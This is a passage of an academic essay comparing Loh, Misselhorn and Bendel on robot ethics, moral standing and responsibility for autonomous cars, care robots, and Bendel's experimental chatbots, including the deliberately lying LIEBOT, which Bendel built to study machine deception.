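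Loh's approach draws on several thinkers. Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist best known for her essay on the cyborg, attacks the boundaries between human, animal and machine. Karen Barad uses quantum mechanics to argue that matter has agency, so that humans are only one component of any event. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh work directly on robots. Gunkel treats the question of the machine as the counterpart of the question of the animal, a pairing that goes back to Descartes, who put animals and machines on the same level. Coeckelbergh, whose group in Vienna Loh belonged to while writing the book, argues that moral standing arises from relations. He also points out that we have no guarantee that other people have inner lives.

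If inner lives are inaccessible, we can only consider how machines appear and what they do to us. Loh accordingly defends a version of the "weak AI" thesis, which a textbook definition that Loh quoted in 2017 describes as the claim that machines could act *as if* they were intelligent. Loh adds that acting as if is enough. This fits awkwardly with the inclusive approach, because a simulated capacity is still ascribed to a single machine, and the capacity it simulates is human.

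In the same podcast, Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe institute for technology assessment, objected that a person who only pretended to love him would hurt him, and asked Loh whether care-home residents should therefore be told that their robot's feelings are an imitation. Loh replied that actors feign emotions too, and audiences value them for it. A care robot that patients find repulsive cannot do its job, whereas a mine-clearing robot should not encourage affection, because soldiers who grieve for it when it explodes may be unable to do their own jobs. The distinction between uses is sensible, but the comparison with the theatre does not answer Bareis's objection, because audiences know that they are watching actors, while a resident with dementia may not know that the seal on their lap is a machine.

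On the inclusive approach, the moral standing of a beaten robot depends on the relations it is part of. If a carer smashes a Paro that a patient has grown attached to, the carer has done more than damage equipment. The approach offers much less guidance when a man is alone with a machine he never cared for. This is a serious gap in a theory of moral standing, because the same reasoning seems to leave a stray dog unprotected if nobody has a relation to it. Bendel's criterion protects the dog without requiring such a relation. A defender of the inclusive approach could reply that a man who beats the dog thereby enters into a relation with it. But he enters into a relation with the robot in the same way when he beats it, so the theory needs another reason to treat the dog and the robot differently.

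### Who answers for a self-driving car

Responsibility is a harder test, because after an accident people want to know who must answer for it. In Loh's 2017 example, children run in front of an autonomous car that can no longer stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it will probably kill or badly injure them. If it swerves into the oncoming traffic, or through a bridge railing and down a slope, the driver will die, and others may too.

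Loh's traditional account sets communication, agency and judgement as the conditions for bearing responsibility, and all three come in degrees. Communication means being able to answer for what one has done. Agency requires autonomy, some knowledge of consequences, awareness of the context and influence on events. Judgement means being able to assess an action by reasons and standards. In the law journal article *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, Loh (2018) compared the robot Kismet's responsibility to that of an infant or some animals, and Cog's to that of a young child. Loh thought the driving systems of the time might communicate and judge as well as Cog, but their designers had good reasons for strictly limiting their autonomy. The car therefore cannot be the responsible party, since better qualified candidates are always available.

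In 2017 Loh held the driver, even one who was not steering, responsible for moral decisions that the traffic code did not settle, while the manufacturer had to ensure that the car worked safely. Since an emergency leaves no time to think, drivers would record their principles beforehand, perhaps in a questionnaire, and the car would read this moral profile from an electronic key or a phone. Loh thought manufacturers should not build in a standard response, because this would infringe the driver's autonomy. One difficulty is that the children have not agreed to the driver's principles.

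The 2019 book takes the opposite position. Following the German ethics commission on automated driving, Loh now wants the car to have a standard response, which is to look for a safe way round and, if there is none, to brake as hard as possible in its lane, whoever is harmed. On legal liability, Loh writes that the person at the wheel is no longer liable and the algorithm cannot be guilty, so only the manufacturers could be liable. Even their liability is hard to establish, because the fault may lie in the original program or in something the system learned later.

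For cases in which responsibility is scattered like this, Loh adapts the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser's idea of a "responsibility network", in which everyone involved in an event bears responsibility to the degree that they have the necessary competences. The network for road traffic includes drivers, owners, sellers, programmers and designers, as well as lawyers, driving instructors and the public. Nobody is responsible for "traffic" as a whole, so Loh breaks it down into smaller matters, such as the safety of road users, getting quickly from A to B, and a public debate about dilemmas. Loh asks five questions about each: who is responsible, for what, to whom, on whose account, and by what norms. One party can have several of these roles. Parents are responsible for their children's welfare, for example, and the children are also the reason the responsibility exists. A car cannot be the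 responsible party, though someone can be responsible for it.

Loh notes that civil law already does something similar. An injured person can claim damages from the car's keeper, who may recover the money from the manufacturer, who may in turn claim it from the software company. The network works well for sorting out the contributions of many people, but it does less to address the responsibility gap that worries Misselhorn. If nobody could foresee what the car would do, dividing responsibility by competence may give each person a share too small to justify blame.

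The inclusive account goes further than the network, in which each party's competence still matters. Bareis (2020), reviewing the book in *Roboterethik: Abgesang auf die anthropologische Prämisse?* ("A swan song for the anthropological premise?"), quotes its central claim that responsibility takes place only in the interaction between beings and cannot be ascribed to a single being. In the accident, responsibility would belong to the driver, the car, the software and the road together.

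Loh had made a strong objection to this in the 2018 article, a year before the book came out. There Loh criticises theorists who speak of "system responsibility" when they cannot find a responsible person. Loh calls "system" an empty phrase in this role, because in practice we always look for someone able to shoulder the responsibility. It is difficult to see why an "arrangement" of humans and machines should do better. Schwerzmann makes a related point about critical posthumanism in general: being caught up in a web of responses is different from taking responsibility for a response. Some participants also have far more power over decisions than others, and a theory that overlooks this is odd for a movement so concerned with domination.

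### Bareis's two worries

Bareis admires the book but doubts both halves of its theory of responsibility. He thinks Loh's three conditions are so low that algorithms easily meet them. An algorithm communicates because it receives an input and returns an output, has room to act because it has a range of possible solutions to search, and, if it learns, judges because it scores its own results. He asks whether that is enough for moral responsibility.

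Loh's texts allow a fairly good reply. Returning an output is much less than answering for an action, and the 2018 article adds requirements, such as knowledge of consequences, that Bareis's algorithm may not meet. Loh also concluded there that machines could at best bear legal, social, political or economic responsibility in a reduced sense, and no moral responsibility. The reply is weakened, though, because Loh accepts functional equivalents of all three conditions without saying when an equivalent is good enough. This mattered little when the examples were Kismet and Cog, but today's language models can explain and defend a decision at length, so the condition of communication excludes far fewer machines.

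Bareis also worries about the inclusive half, asking whether we can give up the moral difference between humans and robots without weakening human responsibility. Wendland raised the same point in the podcast, asking whether society might end up handing its decision-making power to machines. Loh answered that it could if people went about it wrongly, but added that the posthumanist vision lay far in the future and that nobody could simply discard the old distinctions. Loh also wants people to ask of each robot who determines its tasks, who has authority over it and whom it discriminates against.

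Loh gives a firmer answer in the 2018 article. Designers, users and all the other humans involved bear the primary responsibility, and probably never hand it over completely. Very advanced machines might one day relieve them of part of it, as nearly grown-up children relieve their parents. But Loh adds that this holds as long as we regard humans as the only genuine moral agents. Inclusive approaches challenge that assumption, so Loh's best defence of human responsibility relies on an exclusive approach.

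Loh could keep both the inclusive and the exclusive approaches by using them for different purposes. Lenhart (2020), in *Rezension*, describes the inclusive approaches in the book as supplementing the exclusive ones, and on that reading they need not replace the search for a responsible person. They would show how a car, its software and the layout of a road shape what a driver can do, and the traditional account would then determine who is responsible. This position is more defensible than the claim that no individual can bear responsibility, but it is also less radical, and Misselhorn could accept most of it.

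## What each has contributed to scholarship and public debate

### Misselhorn's care system

Misselhorn's functional moral agents act on moral values, so someone has to put those values into the machine. Researchers distinguish top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways of doing this.

In a top-down design, programmers give a machine rules, principles or laws to follow, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. If–then rules suit computers well. But Decker (2022), in *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen*, a review essay on three books about robots, points out that someone must interpret a situation before applying a rule to it. A rule against endangering patients does not settle whether a frail man may walk to the garden alone, and different rules may apply under two reasonable readings of the situation.

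In a bottom-up design, the machine starts with some basic abilities and learns from cases people have already judged, or by imitation and trial and error. Some researchers hoped to raise robots like children. The danger is that the machine will learn from people who behave badly. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, learned from its users and was posting racist messages within hours. A hybrid design lets the machine learn within a framework of fixed rules.

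Loh explains these approaches too, but Misselhorn has a plan for building something with the hybrid one. Her system would help to care for old people, and the plan, as Decker describes it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers find out which values matter in such care from the users' point of view.
2. They turn the values into concrete scenarios, including some in which the values conflict. Misselhorn gives a central role here to experimental philosophy, which studies people's judgements with surveys and experiments.
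3. Users decide what should happen in each scenario.
4. The system uses these decisions as data and adapts to them.

In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Dr. Catrin Misselhorn*, from about 2019, Misselhorn mentions the conflict between avoiding health risks and respecting privacy. If a woman who lives alone has not taken her heart tablets, a system could remind her again or tell her daughter. Some users would want the daughter to know at once, while others would regard the call as a betrayal, so the system should treat them differently. Misselhorn follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people in a liberal democracy will go on disagreeing about some ethical questions, but she does not conclude that morality is a matter of taste. She said she was "dreaming" of such a system, and it still did not exist when Decker wrote in 2022.

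The design is awkwardly circular, because the system has to collect a good deal of information about someone to learn how much they value privacy. Decker quotes the roboticist Jochen Steil, who says that assistance robots have two faces, help and surveillance. Limits on what the system may record would have to be among its fixed rules, because it would already have the data by the time it learned that a user objected.

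Decker also has doubts about the general case for care robots. Misselhorn argues that Germany has a growing number of old people and too few carers, so carers would not lose their jobs if machines took over some tasks. Decker asks why this argument is popular, since nursing researchers describe good care as work on feelings and relationships, in which carers combine general knowledge with an understanding of the particular person. He reports that people running research programmes often choose a robot before anyone has asked what carers need. Misselhorn does plan to begin by asking users which values matter to them, but that is a different question from whether they want a machine at all.

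### Her verdicts on cars and weapons

Misselhorn opposes letting cars adapt to their owners in this way, because a car also endangers pedestrians, cyclists and children, who never agreed to the owner's values. She calls instead for rules that bind everyone. She is confident that people can accept such rules even where they disagree with them, and cites the German laws on abortion and assisted dying. The second example has become less convincing since February 2020, when the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban on organised assisted suicide.

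Common rules would not close the responsibility gap, which is central to her criticism of autonomous weapons and which she also sees in self-driving cars. In the interview she finds it highly doubtful that users could simply accept responsibility when they switch the machine on, because they would need independent access to the relevant information and enough time to think. This fits her more favourable view of the care system, which follows the values of the person it mainly affects and usually leaves time for a human to step in.

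Loh examines Misselhorn's account of agency in *Roboterethik* as one of five accounts, and Decker explains it at some length. According to IfKI's *Alles nur Fake* (2026), the announcement of a lecture in Hamburg, her book on empathy reached its third edition in 2024 and her book on art its fourth in 2026, and the academy of sciences in Göttingen elected her a full member in 2024. The latest edition of *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* listed there is from 2022, before the release of nearly all the chatbots that people now use.

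The lecture, which IfKI scheduled for 17 September 2026, applies her view of machines to art. She argues that a work of art must have an author, and that being an author means bearing aesthetic responsibility. In her view, AI can be an "aesthetic agent" but cannot bear this responsibility, so it cannot be an author, either alone or together with humans. It produces "fake art", which may look or sound exactly like real art. She also ascribes agency without responsibility to moral machines, but the idea is more controversial in art, where many people would judge a poem by its words without asking who is responsible for it.

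### Bendel's chatbots

Bendel's LADYBIRD was one of several machines he designed for his students to build. Most of the others were chatbots, partly because students of business information systems already had the skills to program them.

GOODBOT (2013) was Bendel's response to company chatbots that had reacted badly to talk of suicide. He wrote seven "meta-rules", among them that the chatbot must not lie or pretend to be human, and three students programmed it. GOODBOT first asked users for details such as their age and sex. It then searched their messages for expressions such as "suicide" or "I have lost my job" and gave points for each. As the points added up, it moved through three levels. On the first two it asked questions and tried to cheer the user up, and on the third it gave out an emergency number. It was supposed to check the user's internet address to find a number for the right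 country. This conflicted with another of its rules, which protected privacy, and the developers had decided in advance which rule took priority.

GOODBOT has an almost purely top-down design. It showed that a few students could build a chatbot that responded to signs of distress, but it ran on a single offline computer and was hardly usable in practice. It could not show whether such a program would help anyone, and checking messages against a list of expressions will miss people who hint at their despair.

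LIEBOT (2016) searched the internet for an answer that was probably true and then falsified it using one of seven strategies. Some strategies negated the statement, while others replaced words with the help of online services. LIEBOT lied in about 80 per cent of cases. The nose of its on-screen figure grew when it used one of the strategies. Bendel wanted to understand machines that spread falsehoods so that people could guard against them, and the project produced advice for programmers and users.

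LIEBOT produced its most interesting result by accident, when a newspaper asked it who Angela Merkel was. It replied that she was the German chancellor and the best rapper in the world, and its makers could not immediately explain why. LIEBOT did not learn, but nobody could predict most of its answers because it drew on so many outside sources. This is another reason not to treat unpredictability as a sign of agency. LIEBOT eventually stopped working because some of the outside services it relied on closed and the project had no budget for repairs.

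Work on BESTBOT began in March 2018. Bendel wanted to combine GOODBOT's purpose with LIEBOT's connections to the internet and add face recognition, so that the chatbot could compare what users wrote with how they looked and detect, for example, that someone who typed "I'm fine" was crying. But a program that reads emotions from faces can also be used for spying, especially if an outsider gains access to it. Bendel openly accepted this risk and cared more about provoking discussion of it than about making the prototype secure. GOODBOT had raised a small conflict between help and privacy, which became the main subject of BESTBOT and which Misselhorn's care system would also face.

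### Advice to the Bundestag

In June 2016 the German parliament's committee on the digital agenda held an expert discussion on robots. In his written answers, *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, Bendel (2016) suggested that a robot tax and a limit on the share of robots in a company might make sense where robots replace employees. He thought society should receive part of the profits, perhaps as an unconditional basic income. He deferred to the lawyers on liability, but wanted responsibility to run "from the top down", so that the politicians and managers who push automation through bear more of it than programmers.

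He also opposed building complex moral machines that decide whether people live or die. Among his reasons were that people would get out of practice at making moral decisions and that the bereaved cannot direct their grief or anger at a machine. The second reason is weaker, because under his own principle of responsibility they can be angry with politicians and managers. In general, he recommended that machines supply analyses and humans decide, at least where the decision concerns other people.

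That procedure is no use in a car that has half a second to react. Bendel advises that such a car should brake in an emergency but should neither count its possible human victims nor compare them by their characteristics. He does not object to such calculations about animals, and wants cars to brake even for small ones if the road behind is clear. Decker reports that the ethics commission that advised the German transport ministry in 2017 also held that nobody should leave the weighing of human victims to a machine. This does not show that the commission listened to Bendel, and his answers to the Bundestag show that politicians asked for his opinion, not that they acted on it. His position also has a drawback, since a car that does not count victims may kill three people where it could have killed two. Bendel told the committee only that the smallest number of victims is not *always* the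 best solution, but his advice on cars depends on a stronger claim.

He also criticized the committee's idea of an ethics commission. He supported one in principle, but complained that such bodies gave too much room to theologians and that the Deutscher Ethikrat had hardly any expertise in the field. The second complaint is dated because the council has since published a report on humans and machines.

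### The handbook and Bendel's recent work

The *Handbuch Maschinenethik* is probably Bendel's most useful service to other scholars. It covers machine ethics, robot ethics, the philosophy of technology and robot law, and its contributors disagree with one another. They include Misselhorn, Loh, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, the lawyer Eric Hilgendorf and the computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira. A note on Bendel's website, *About the "Handbuch Maschinenethik"*, presents the book as a counterpart to the American research that dominates the field. According to the note, written a little over a year after publication, the book had been downloaded 53,000 times and an article on BESTBOT was ready for a second edition. The number of downloads is high for a specialised book, but it does not show how many people read it.

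Bendel's newer projects use language models. *Abstracts*, a page summarising his English-language articles, reports a test of Miss Tammy, the chatbot for online etiquette, with pupils aged 14 to 16. Miss Tammy did better on politeness, appropriateness and clarity than the standard version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Its developer gave it instructions in ordinary language and a collection of etiquette rules to consult. The underlying model had learned its behaviour from data, so the result resembles a hybrid design, although the rules were added later and do not strictly confine the model.

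In another study, from 2025, Bendel and three co-authors put three versions of the trolley problem to the models LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen, varying the age, nationality and gender in the prompts. They compared the answers with human responses from the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey. Mistral tended to intervene too often, Qwen intervened less and LLaMA was in between. Nationality in particular made a significant difference. The models are no longer new, but the result supports Bendel's earlier advice against leaving such choices to machines.

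Most of his other articles from 2025 and 2026 are about social robots, including small ones that people wear around the neck and might take to Mars as companions for astronauts. He has also worked on a program that describes live images from wildlife cameras to blind people. Much of this work has moved somewhat away from the question of whether a machine can have morals.

### Loh's book and its reviewers

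Loh's *Roboterethik* brings together a range of literature for German readers but offers no machine or design of its own. Alongside the standard English-language accounts of moral agency, it presents Kate Darling's case for robot rights, which is that they would help humans remain humane. It also presents two posthumanist approaches, Donna Haraway's ethics of kinship, which can include robots, and Lucy Suchman's "ethics of reconfiguration", in which humans and nonhumans continually shape each other.

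Loh tests the positions on five robots, and these examples make the theory accessible to beginners. The robots are Kismet, Cog, the robotic seal Paro, iCub (which resembles a child aged two to four) and BlessU-2, a blessing robot that an artist built for an exhibition on the Reformation.

The book ends with a call for more ethics in the teaching of technology. Lenhart reports that Loh wants it in school lessons on ethics and computer science, in technical training and in companies. Loh argues that technology is not neutral, since its makers' values and circumstances shape it, and hopes that better-informed people will be less inclined to reject robots outright or welcome them without reservation. Bendel had asked the Bundestag for something similar, and information ethics is a compulsory subject at his school. However, his remarks on responsibility point to a limit of the proposal, because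 an engineer who has learned to recognise a moral problem may still have no power to delay the product. Managers would therefore need the lessons at least as much.

Reviewers have generally liked the book as an introduction. Decker calls Loh's choice of five areas of application clever, because nearly all the ethical questions about robots come up in them. Lenhart praises the tables and the critical interim assessments, and finds the inclusive approaches exciting. Her one complaint is that readers sometimes lose track among so many positions that differ only in part. She also notes that Loh does not directly evaluate the inclusive approaches, although Loh's sympathy for them is obvious. This shortcoming is more serious than Lenhart suggests, since readers most need help judging the book's least familiar ideas. Jascha Bareis's criticism of the theory of responsibility goes deeper than either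 review.

Decker's essay also suggests that the posthumanist part of Loh's project has far to go in persuading researchers who advise governments. He holds that a robot with interests of its own would eventually refuse to work and would then no longer be a tool, and that existing machines calculate but do not really decide. He says that the idea of dissolving the division between human and machine would need a separate discussion, and moves on to policy.

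Since then Loh has turned more towards feminist philosophy of technology, the subject of the 2025 textbook.

### Who hears them

Misselhorn and Bendel wrote for the same issue of APuZ, which reaches teachers and other readers interested in politics. Misselhorn has otherwise addressed the public mainly through paperbacks, lectures and a political foundation. Loh's *Roboterethik* is also an inexpensive paperback. Loh has discussed its ideas in a podcast made by researchers in Karlsruhe and appears in the programme of the phil.cologne festival. Editions, downloads and festival invitations have no common measure, so they cannot be used to rank the three by audience.

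Bendel has had the most contact with the press, in large part because of his machines. He has also long written for general readers. In 2016 he published an article on GOODBOT in the online magazine *Telepolis* and a collection of essays, *Die Moral in der Maschine*. Journalists could also try out his machines. The tabloid *Bild am Sonntag* spent hours questioning LIEBOT, and when Tay began posting racist messages, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* rang Bendel in California at three in the morning. A Swiss Sunday paper ran a headline saying that LIEBOT was a better liar than any human, which left out Bendel's own question of whether a machine can lie at all.
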